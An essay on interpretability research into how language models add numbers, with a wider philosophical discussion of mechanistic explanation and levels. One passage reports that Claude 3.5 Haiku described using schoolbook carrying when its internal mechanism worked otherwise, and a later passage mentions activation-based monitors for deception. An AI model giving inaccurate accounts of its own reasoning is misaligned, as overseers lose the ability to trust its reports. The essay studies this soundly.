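A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern that the researchers had identified by eye. Ablating all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. Ablating the neurons whose patterns fitted a particular prompt reduced accuracy more. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

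Prompts that the models answered wrongly had more matching neurons on average than prompts they answered correctly, but these neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit. The researchers had expected that the models might instead fail on prompts for which they had too few rules.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised sums. The ablations are good evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence against an algorithm. A neuron that computes only whether the result is even would still look like an isolated rule if it were one part of a single algorithm.

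### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

They described the activity for a number $a$ with nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

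$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

These are circles like those in the small networks, each described by its period $T$, the number of steps in a full turn. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 36 and 86 fall on the same point because they have the same last digit. On the circle with period 100, the numbers from 0 to 99 go round once. Adding the straight line for $a$ stretches the circles into a helix.

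To test whether GPT-J relies on the helix, the researchers used activation patching at the position of the first number. Inserting the real activity for $a$ raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. The nine directions along which the activity varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the good fit.

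According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J then adds with the Clock algorithm, which small networks seemed to use for modular addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. With only 1 per cent of its neurons working normally, the model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75 per cent of that performance.

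Representing numbers on circles makes the model more tolerant of small errors. The numbers in GPT-J also lie almost perfectly along a straight line ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding positions on that line gives the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. A slight error in position on the line is enough to turn 57 into 58, which are on opposite sides of a circle of period 2.

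The evidence for the Clock is much weaker than the evidence for the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. The helix for $a+b$ also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and on some tasks other than addition, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation.

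### Size and last digit in parallel

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs from millions of features, only a few hundred of which are active at a time. They then traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit exactly. A feature on this path responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours sums ending in 5. The closest such sums to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the model outputs 95. The estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. No part has to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because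 the estimate already includes it.

Suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the inputs weakened the estimate but didn't affect the last-digit path. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no explicit sum. In one citation, the volume number ended in 6 and the journal had started just after a year ending in 9, so the year of publication had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as they expected.

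These precise predictions came true. But the features only approximate the MLPs' activity, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent on general text, so the account may be missing parts of the mechanism.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. The training data contain many human explanations of addition, and a model can learn to reproduce them whatever method it uses to add. We would expect much the same explanation under any of the candidate mechanisms, so it provides almost no evidence about which one the model uses.

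Steps that a model writes *before* its answer are different, because they are part of the input it uses to produce that answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a model received its own written reasoning for 100 sums. It answered 19 per cent correctly when the reasoning stopped two-thirds of the way through, and 89 per cent when the reasoning was complete. Some of that difference may come from copying, since 90 of the complete texts ended in the right answer.

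### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when we translate each account into the terms of the others. For 36 + 59, they describe the two main pieces of information like this:

| | Neurons | Helix | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum ends in 5 | Neurons that respond to certain remainders | Halfway round the circle of period 10 | A feature for a pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9 |
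| The sum is about 95 | Neurons that respond to a range of results | Position on the circle of period 100 and along the line | A feature for sums near 92 |

GPT-J's mistakes fit all three columns. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. A model that gets the last digit right and the size slightly wrong would make these errors, whichever parts we use to describe it. The errors are evidence against a faulty carry. If GPT-J sometimes failed to carry, answers that were 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this.

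The accounts disagree about whether all the important parts are periodic. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 but not from 250 to 280 does not have a period of 100. Haiku also has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, and waves describe these features poorly. Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of prompts, because Nikankin and colleagues used results up to 1,000 and Kantamneni and Tegmark only up to 198. Recording the same neurons over the larger range would show which of them respond periodically.

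The accounts also differ on how the parts work together. In the rule-based account, independent rules each push the model towards some answers, and it gives the right answer because most of them push towards it. In the helix account, neurons with the same period have to produce an angle together. This difference is testable, and a study of calendar questions nearly settled it for one model.

### Adding months as ordinary numbers

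Llama-3.1-8B can answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Its activity at the word "August" places the months on a circle, so we might have expected it to move six steps around that circle, given how small networks do modular addition.

Researchers used a form of activation patching that transfers only the part of the activity that carries the result. When they moved this part from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model produced the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month. Questions with the same answer could give different totals, such as 9 and 21 for September. A model that only counted around the twelve-month cycle would have lost this difference. Even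 when the model named the wrong month, as it did when asked for the month twenty months after October, the transferred activity produced the correct total in 63 per cent of cases, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

In one crucial MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, made most of its contribution to addition. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while ablating all the *other* neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers but not the 12 months of the year.

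Each neuron in a group adds an arrow to that group's circle, and the sum of the arrows points to the answer's remainder when divided by the group's period. For 18 + 4, the arrows in the group of period 5 add up to one that points to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The sum can point to 2 even if no single neuron's arrow does. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the two neurons of period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, which are odd when the answer is even and even when it is odd.

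These results favour a joint computation over a set of independent rules, since independent rules would not be expected to add up to an angle. They also confirm much of what Nikankin and colleagues reported, because each of the 28 neurons individually responds to a simple pattern in the numbers.

The neurons also give some evidence about multiplication. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two signals. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiplied a signal that depended on the starting point by one that depended on the number of steps, which is the kind of product the Clock requires. In ordinary addition, however, both signals depended on both numbers, so we still can't say that the model uses the Clock's formula there. The researchers also had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts contribute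 too.

### A carry that passes the test

None of these accounts includes an explicit carry, but a carry is natural to look for. Suppose Llama3.1-8B has a variable that is 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. This variable is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If we transfer its value from the second sum to the first, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a part of the activity that passes this test, but showed that the model hardly uses it. Earlier searches had looked only for directions that a rotation of the activity could isolate, and had failed. Sutter's group allowed a slightly more flexible linear map, which mixes two directions, and the transfer then usually changed the answer as predicted.

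They then examined the plane that contains the two directions. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction. Moving along the other, which was roughly perpendicular, changed the answer by 10. The map had linked the two, so a difference along the first now produced movement along the second. Similarly, an engineer could make a calculator's battery sensor control its display by running a wire between them, but would learn nothing from this about how the calculator divides.

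Ablating the whole plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and ablating random planes left it at about 99.1. With the same method, Sutter and colleagues made the carry direction shift answers by amounts other than 10. In Pythia-1B, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb, although English has no such rule. They proved that a suitable linear map always exists if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Causal abstraction can therefore produce false matches even when it is restricted to linear maps.

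The small effect of the ablation is strong evidence that the model does not use this particular carry, though other parts might have compensated for its loss. The model could also represent a carry elsewhere. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports another failed attempt to control a model's sums through a learned carry subspace, and rightly warns that such a failure does not show that the model lacks carry information.

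Errors in much longer sums provide some evidence from the level of behaviour. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), two kinds of error make up 87.9 per cent of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one kind, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. In the other, called a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when two digits add up to 9, or fails to when they add up to 10. If a model gets each such case wrong independently with probability $p$, its probability of getting a sum with $n$ of them right is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 82 per cent for $p = 0.02$ and $n = 10$. The errors largely followed this pattern.

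A model that estimates sums should make errors most often near such boundaries, while one that applies a carry rule imperfectly could fail just as easily when two digits add up to 17. The errors therefore make approximation somewhat more likely. But these models produce long answers over many tokens, and they may add differently from a model that produces 95 in one step.

### More features than neurons

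The disagreement over addition is partly about what to count as a part. Neurons are the obvious choice, but researchers have long suspected that networks spread concepts over many of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

Its modern form is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activity. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but three features can share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

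| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network reads a feature by multiplying the activity by that feature's direction and adding up the results. When only A is active, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. A neuron that replaces negative values with zero removes the two false readings. If A and B are active together, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only when features rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, there is room for far more directions, with much smaller overlaps between them.

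If the hypothesis is right, a single neuron's activity is ambiguous, and researchers need a way to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train for this purpose on another network's activity $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The list $f$ contains the strength of each learned feature and is usually much longer than $x$. The matrix $D$ contains the features' directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The first term of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active features. Anthropic's study of Haiku used a related method that predicts the MLPs' output instead of reconstructing their input.

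The researchers' choices of $\lambda$ and the number of features affect the result. With more features, one broad feature can split into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for numbers can split into features for different kinds of number. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have no principled way to decide which of these divisions is right.

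Changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights can also change the features. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features were unstable between training runs but the subspaces they spanned were reproducible. For example, on the circle of period 10, one run might learn five directions, for the last digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another run might learn the five directions halfway between them. Both sets span the same plane. A second run would therefore still support the claim that the model represents last digits in that plane, but it might not support the claim that the model has a special feature for the digit 6.

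This makes the helix a somewhat safer description of how a model represents numbers than any list of learned features. There is still good evidence for the features in Haiku, because swapping them changed the answers as predicted. Repeating the experiment with independently trained features would show how much of the account depends on one particular set.

### The return to neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated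 concepts at the same time.

Both findings are compatible with superposition, but they challenge the inference that superposition makes neurons useless as parts. In the example with three features, neuron 1 is positive only for A but negative for both B and C, while neuron 2 is positive only for B and negative only for C. If each neuron's positive and negative directions are counted separately, three of the four directions correspond to a single feature, even though the network stores three features in two neurons. Similarly, a neuron could serve two purposes in different contexts and still be easy to interpret in each.

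Neurons also have a technical advantage. A network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so neurons are units of the computation whatever method researchers use to study it. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such status, because later layers use them only in weighted sums. A neuron's weights also stay the same when researchers repeat their analysis.

The research on addition supports treating neurons as the relevant parts, since 28 of them accounted for most of one MLP's contribution to the addition. But their function became clear only when Feucht and colleagues grouped them by period and summed their contributions. Similarly, Hu and colleagues describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read the details of a task from the population after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for them. They also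 cite a study of artificial networks in which a neuron's selectivity was sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. They recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis to test, which seems right.

### Whether to explain large models from their parts

A more basic objection is that no choice of small parts will explain a large model. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability as reductionist. Their criticism has some force. Engineers knew every transistor in a microprocessor, but that knowledge did not reveal its adder, and a language model has billions of weights that nobody designed. After several years of work on two-digit addition, one of the simplest things these models do, researchers have still not isolated the step that combines the two numbers.

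Williams and colleagues reject the charge, arguing that a mechanistic explanation can stop at any level and need not treat the lowest level as the most important or the most real. They also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. They think we should judge a division into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best division for controlling a model's output may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

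Two different descriptions of how a model adds numbers can both be true, and which one is more useful depends on the question. To predict how the answers will change when two particular neurons fail, we need to know the period of those neurons. To explain why the model ends a citation with 1995, it is more convenient to use a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

Being useful for intervention is not enough to show that something is part of a mechanism. Sutter and colleagues could reliably control Llama3.1-8B's answers using the carry direction, but that direction was not a component of how the model adds. Even if several ways of dividing a mechanism into parts are right, some are wrong, so a proposed part should also pass the usual ablation test for a component.

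In practice, it is unclear how much of a large model anyone can explain in this way. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which looks for methods that help with particular safety tasks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was moving towards the pragmatic approach, concentrating on safety work that could be useful within 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to reach. The team has had more success with tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet trust them as the main safeguard.

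The decision is evidence about what is feasible in the near future, not about whether parts can explain large models in principle. It also changes what researchers need to know. Researchers can tell from activity in Llama3.1-8B whether a sum involves a carry, so a tool that reported "this sum has a carry" would be correct even if the model never uses that information to add. Correct information may be enough for a monitor that looks for signs of deception. It would not be enough for someone trying to repair the model's arithmetic, because changing a signal the model doesn't use would not fix its mistakes.

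## What the cases share, and why a finding bears on some explanations only

A fact about a system's parts can be true and precise without helping to explain a behaviour, while a much coarser fact can rule out most of the candidate explanations. For example, Llama3.1-8B encodes accurate information about carries but hardly uses it when it adds. The table gives the most informative finding from each of the eight cases except the microprocessor, where no single finding was decisive.

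| Behaviour | Finding | Direction | What it excluded | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice find a hidden platform | Mice without NMDA receptors in the main neurons of CA1 still learned the maze | Below | Explanations in which this learning always needs NMDA-dependent LTP in CA1 | LTP elsewhere, or a substitute that took over in these mice |
| Flies detect the direction of motion | Slow, fast and slow inputs contact the T4 cell in a row | Organisation | Either of the classic two-input models by itself | Whether the effects arise in the cell's voltage or its calcium signal |
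| A microprocessor starts a video game | Each of 186 transistors stopped only one game when stuck on | Below | Almost nothing | Whether the games share circuits or have their own |
| Neurons move a crab's or lobster's stomach | The order and timing of the bursts | Above | Almost 98 per cent of 20 million simulated circuits | 452,516 circuits |
| Small networks add modulo a fixed number | Pairs of numbers form a disc, not a ring, in the input to neurons of one frequency | Organisation | The Clock as the main method | Whether attention also does a little multiplication |
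| One-layer transformers track a hidden state | Attention can only add up a separate contribution from each token | Organisation | Exact step-by-step updating by attention | How the MLP corrects the sum |
| Language models learn a task from examples | Accuracy depends much more on function-vector heads than on induction heads | Below | Induction heads as the main mechanism in larger models | How function-vector heads work |
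| A language model adds months | Activity moved from a question about months into an ordinary sum gives a total, never a month | Below | Counting round a circle of 12 months | How the model combines the two numbers |

Findings about parts, organisation and environment all excluded some candidate explanations, but more detailed findings did not always exclude more. Disabling 3,510 transistors one at a time narrowed the explanations of the chip's behaviour less than the timing of a few bursts narrowed those of the stomach rhythm. In the fly and the last three cases, researchers identified a part that matters and then had to find out how it affects the system's behaviour.

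Biologists know all the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the connections between them. According to Craver and colleagues, biologists now understand from start to finish how the worm backs away when something touches its head. Yet *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* describes our understanding of how the worm's structure produces its behaviour as frustratingly incomplete. Both can be right, because the same wiring diagram can be enough to explain one behaviour and not others.

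This is what it means for relevance to be local. A finding about a part helps us choose between explanations of a behaviour if it meets four conditions:

- The part contributes to that behaviour.
- The candidate mechanisms disagree about how probable the finding is.
- The finding holds under the conditions in which the behaviour occurs.
- If the finding comes from another system, the relevant parts of the two systems correspond.

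### Parts that contribute

T4 and T5 cells meet the first condition, because blocking them stopped the fly's tangential cells from responding to motion. Facts about how T4 combines its inputs are therefore relevant to how the fly detects direction. The carry direction in Llama3.1-8B does not meet this condition, since removing the direction hardly affected accuracy. We could study in detail how the model represents carries there and learn very little about how it adds.

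Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish information that a system represents from information that it uses. They cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity in large parts of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicted how people categorised the object. Artificial networks can also encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they learned.

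Ablating the carry direction was still informative, because the result counts against every candidate explanation in which that direction does the carrying. So a part's contribution to the behaviour matters for findings about the part's properties, but not for findings about whether it contributes. Contribution also has to be established separately for each behaviour because, as Craver points out, a single cell may be a component in some of the things a hippocampus does but not others.

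### Candidates that disagree

For two candidates, Bayes' rule takes a simpler form:

$$\frac{P(M_1\mid E)}{P(M_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid M_1)}{P(E\mid M_2)}\times\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If this ratio is 1, the finding does not change the odds, however certain or detailed it is.

The network that learned addition modulo 113 relied on five of 56 possible frequencies. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies from 56. If every choice is equally likely whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, the five that researchers found have a probability of about one in 3.8 million under either. The finding is precise, but because it is equally probable under both algorithms, the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who gave the Clock a probability of 0.6 and the Pizza 0.4 should keep those probabilities.

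The disc meets this condition. If the disc has a probability of 0.01 under the Clock and 0.9 under the Pizza, finding it lowers the odds in favour of the Clock from 1.5 to 0.017, and the Clock's probability from 60 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Saying whether the pairs form a disc or a ring takes far less information than listing five frequencies, but the shape is what differs between the two algorithms.

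A likelihood ratio compares particular candidate explanations. The five frequencies are strong evidence against the explanation that the network has only memorised its answers, since such a network would not be expected to depend on five waves, but they do not help in choosing between the Clock and the Pizza. A finding can therefore become irrelevant as research advances, because the candidates it could distinguish are no longer in question.

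The same reasoning applies when researchers use brain scans to infer what someone is thinking. Weiskopf, in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, cites the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, who warns that activity in a region is weak evidence for a particular mental process if many other processes also activate that region. Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve the process and 60 per cent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.3, whereas it would be 16 if the second figure were 5 per cent.

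### The right conditions

Researchers often study parts in simplified settings. Craver's examples are LTP in cultured cells and the hippocampus in thin slices of tissue. He considers such experiments essential, but warns that a part may behave differently in the intact mechanism.

The T4 cell recordings avoided this problem because the researchers measured the cells' resistance in living flies while edges moved across the flies' field of view. In one model of the crab's stomach circuit, removing the A-type potassium current destroyed the rhythm at 10 °C but hardly affected it at 25 °C. An experiment at 10 °C would correctly show that the rhythm depends on the current at that temperature, but this result would be misleading as an explanation of the rhythm in warm water.

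We are often unsure whether a laboratory result holds in the working system. Let $q$ be the probability that it does. In that case, let the result have probability $a$ under one candidate and $b$ under the other. If it doesn't hold, the result tells us nothing about the mechanism and has the same probability $c$ under both. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{qa+(1-q)c}{qb+(1-q)c}$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the ratio is 9 if the result certainly holds, 2.3 if there is only a one-half chance that it holds, and 1 if it certainly doesn't. Doubt about the conditions can remove most of a finding's value, though not all of it. Repeating a measurement in the working system may therefore be more useful than making the original measurement more precise.

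### From one system to another

The formula also applies to findings from a different system, if $q$ is the probability that the relevant parts correspond. T4 and T5 cells do the same job in the same fly, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones, but the explanation of how T4 amplifies its signal doesn't transfer to T5, which has the relevant channel in a different place.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of function-vector heads across models was better supported. They used the same test to identify these heads separately in each of 12 language models, and then ablated them in each. They therefore had evidence that heads in different models corresponded before they compared the models, instead of assuming it.

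Parts can also correspond in some properties but not others. Biologists can identify the LP neuron in every crab, but its conductances vary several-fold between animals. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A claim about the algorithm may therefore transfer to another model or a later stage of training even when a claim about a particular attention head does not.

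Hu and colleagues apply this caution to scientists who train a network on biological data, for example, and then examine it to learn about biology. The network may predict the data by a method very different from the process that produced them. Scientists can draw hypotheses from the network's mechanism, but they have to test these with new measurements or experiments outside the network.

### The layer cake

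Local relevance conflicts with an older and simpler view, which philosophers often call the layer-cake picture. In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, Oppenheim and Putnam wanted to counteract specialisation by unifying science. They proposed six layers, from elementary particles up to societies, in which the things in each layer are parts of those in the layer above. Science would become unified as researchers explained the theories of each layer in terms of the layer below.

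If the world were like this, it would be natural to expect a discovery about molecules to bear on cells in general. Craver agrees that all cells consist of molecules, but denies that every cell is at a higher level than every molecule. He compares three claims about pyramidal cells, a type of neuron common in the hippocampus:

- "This pyramidal cell is at a lower level than this hippocampus." This is true if the cell contributes to something the hippocampus does.
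- "Pyramidal cells are at a lower level than hippocampi." This is too general, because many pyramidal cells are in other parts of the brain.
- "Cells are at a lower level than organs." This is more general still, and would put the cells of the hippocampus at a lower level than the kidney, although they contribute nothing to its work.

The research on place learning shows why the difference matters. NMDA receptors in CA1 and in the neocortex are the same kind of molecule, so the layer-cake picture puts them in the same layer and does not distinguish them. But the argument from the 1996 experiment depended on that distinction, and it became much weaker once researchers found that the deletion had reached the neocortex as well as CA1.

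A finding can apply to every system and still give no reason to prefer one explanation to another. The law of conservation of energy rules out any mechanism that creates energy from nothing, whether in a crab or a computer, but no serious candidate in any of the eight cases violates it. The limit on copying in one-layer transformers is a more useful general result, since it applies to every network of that design. Researchers still need to know what a particular network does, and how large it is, before the limit excludes any explanation.

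The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested another reason to believe in layers. He proposed that things behave most regularly at certain sizes, and that causes act mostly between things of similar size. Craver replies that nobody has tested this hypothesis and that counterexamples are easy to find, such as a planet whose gravity holds molecules in its atmosphere. Reduction is still possible on Craver's account, but it explains one phenomenon at a time.

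### Whether psychology can ignore the brain

Fodor rejected the layer cake for a different reason in *Special Sciences*, whose subtitle, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's paper. He became one of the main defenders of the autonomy of psychology, the view that psychologists can explain the mind without waiting for findings about the brain. The usual argument for this view is that very different physical systems can have the same psychological states, just as transistors and brass gears can both carry out division.

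*The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015) traces much of this view's appeal to the digital computer. A computer runs many programs on the same hardware, so we can understand a program without knowing the circuits. If the mind is like a program, the material of the brain is unimportant. Putnam, who by then had changed his mind about reduction, wrote in 1975 that "we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter."

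This argument fits the microprocessor well because the same transistors run every game, but it fits a trained neural network less well because the weights store what the network learned in training. Ignoring the weights would therefore mean ignoring the network's counterpart to both the program and the hardware.

Findings about the brain have also helped to choose between psychological theories. Povich, in *Model-based Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes two models, SUSTAIN and ALCOVE, of how people learn to sort objects into categories. Both predict how strongly a person recognises an object on each trial and how much the person corrects an error, but they predict different changes from trial to trial. In 2012 Tyler Davis, Bradley Love and Alison Preston compared these predictions with brain activity. SUSTAIN's predictions correlated significantly with brain activity for both recognition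 and error correction, while ALCOVE's did so only for error correction.

This result is relevant because it is more probable under one model than the other. A strict form of autonomy, in which findings about the brain never bear on psychology, therefore seems wrong. The result doesn't prove that the brain uses SUSTAIN, since a correlation can arise without the brain computing either quantity.

Sober (1999) attacks the argument from many possible mechanisms in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. One weakness of that argument is that an individual system has a particular mechanism, whatever other systems might use. Hundreds of thousands of combinations of settings can produce the pyloric rhythm, but the settings of one crab's circuit help determine whether its rhythm survives at 31 °C.

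Fodor's position is much stronger as a claim about particular questions. Exact conductances are not needed to explain the order of the bursts in the pyloric rhythm, because inhibition and rebound produce the same order with many different conductance values. On this view, researchers discover that a behaviour is autonomous by finding that it stays the same when lower-level details change. They can find the limits of this autonomy in the pyloric rhythm by heating the circuit.

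### Mental processes that share the brain

Weiskopf defends a more moderate form of autonomy. He accepts that neuroscience constrains psychology but argues that a psychological model can be correct even if its parts don't match separate parts of the brain.

His evidence is that mental processes overlap in the brain. In a review of 35 brain-imaging studies, on average, each task involved 3.3 areas of the cortex and each area was involved in 3.4 tasks. An area's function can also depend on which other areas are active at the same time. Two processes that are distinct in a psychological model might therefore use nearly the same areas in different ways.

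Poldrack has proposed that psychologists should reconsider the distinction between two processes if researchers cannot use brain activity to tell them apart. He and his colleagues compared processes involved in self-control and found that switching between tasks was hard to distinguish from choosing a response and from inhibiting one. They took this as a possible sign that task switching is not a separate process.

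Weiskopf thinks this gives too much weight to where activity occurs. He would instead ask whether a proposed process can serve as a "control variable", a term he takes from the philosopher John Campbell. Experimenters should be able to adjust such a variable and produce large, predictable and fairly specific changes in behaviour. For example, psychologists can test for a short-term memory store by giving people a second task that fills it and seeing whether performance suffers as the model predicts. If a psychological model and a neural model both pass such tests, Weiskopf regards both as descriptions of real causes.

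Two processes can share areas without being the same. In the networks that learn modular addition, every neuron in a group with the same frequency receives a mix of the same two coordinates, and no neuron represents either coordinate alone. The coordinates still describe the group's input well, so requiring a separate neuron for each would have meant rejecting a correct explanation.

Besides giving good control over behaviour, a control variable should pass a test of whether the undisturbed system depends on it. The carry direction in Llama3.1-8B gave good control, although the model hardly used it to add. Direct interventions on a brain or a network can create a connection that wasn't there before. Psychologists face less risk of this when they intervene through ordinary instructions and stimuli, because these work through routes that people normally use.

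### Doing without levels

Other critics would keep mechanisms but drop levels. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, bases his objection on the retina, where rods and cones contain the same kind of ion channel, which does a corresponding job in each. On Craver and Bechtel's account, there is no answer to whether a channel in a rod and a channel in a cone are at the same level, because they are parts of different components, even though it would be natural to say that they are at the same level.

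A looser definition could place any two parts of a mechanism at the same level unless one is a component of the other. The channels would then share a level, but so would a whole rod and a channel inside a cone. Even if the definition counted only parts that belong directly to the mechanism, and not to one of its components, the light-catching segment of a rod and a single sodium ion would be at the same level, though their sizes differ by a factor of at least ten million.

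In Eronen's best example, a rod releases glutamate, which binds to receptors on the next cell. The glutamate and the receptor's binding site are parts of different components, so the account gives them no common level. But Craver and Bechtel also hold that causes and effects are always at the same level, and the glutamate clearly affects the receptor.

Eronen reports Craver's reply that he no longer thinks we need a rule for when two things are at the *same* level, and that we only need to know when they are at different levels. Eronen doubts that it then makes sense to speak of levels at all. He would describe mechanisms by composition (what is part of what) and scale, which includes speed as well as size. Fazekas (2018), in *Flat Mechanisms*, also rejects levels and treats a whole as a module in the same set of interacting units as its parts.

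Much of this dispute is about the word "level". Craver's definition still works as a definition of a component, and the glutamate example is a problem only for the further claim that causes and effects must share a level. Eronen also has a good point about scale. In the research on place cells, the important fact about the fast learning rule was that it works over milliseconds, while the events it had to connect were seconds apart. The four conditions for relevance mention parts, behaviours and circumstances but not levels, so they would still apply if everyone adopted Eronen's vocabulary.

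### Patterns that occur in many systems

A different worry is that local relevance makes science too fragmented. Levy argues in *The unity of neuroscience* that Craver's "mosaic" of separate multilevel explanations has fewer problems than the layer cake but is too modest an ideal. He looks for unity in patterns that recur across the nervous system, such as network motifs (small arrangements of connections found in many circuits) and canonical neural computations (operations that many circuits perform). He calls this view "flat" because the unity comes from similarities between systems, not from a hierarchy of levels.

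Patterns of this kind do give findings a wider reach, and we can say how. They change the prior probability of a candidate in a system that nobody has examined yet. Suppose researchers have found a pattern in eight of ten comparable circuits. If they began with no idea how common it was, and treated every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the probability of finding it in the next circuit is

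$$\frac{8+1}{10+2} = 0.75$$

The 75 per cent estimate is a useful starting point, but evidence from the new circuit can outweigh it. An observation that is ten times as probable without the pattern as with it would reduce the odds of the pattern from 3 to 0.3, and its probability from 75 to 23 per cent. The calculation assumes that the ten circuits are a fair sample. Researchers who look for a pattern where they expect it will overestimate how common it is.

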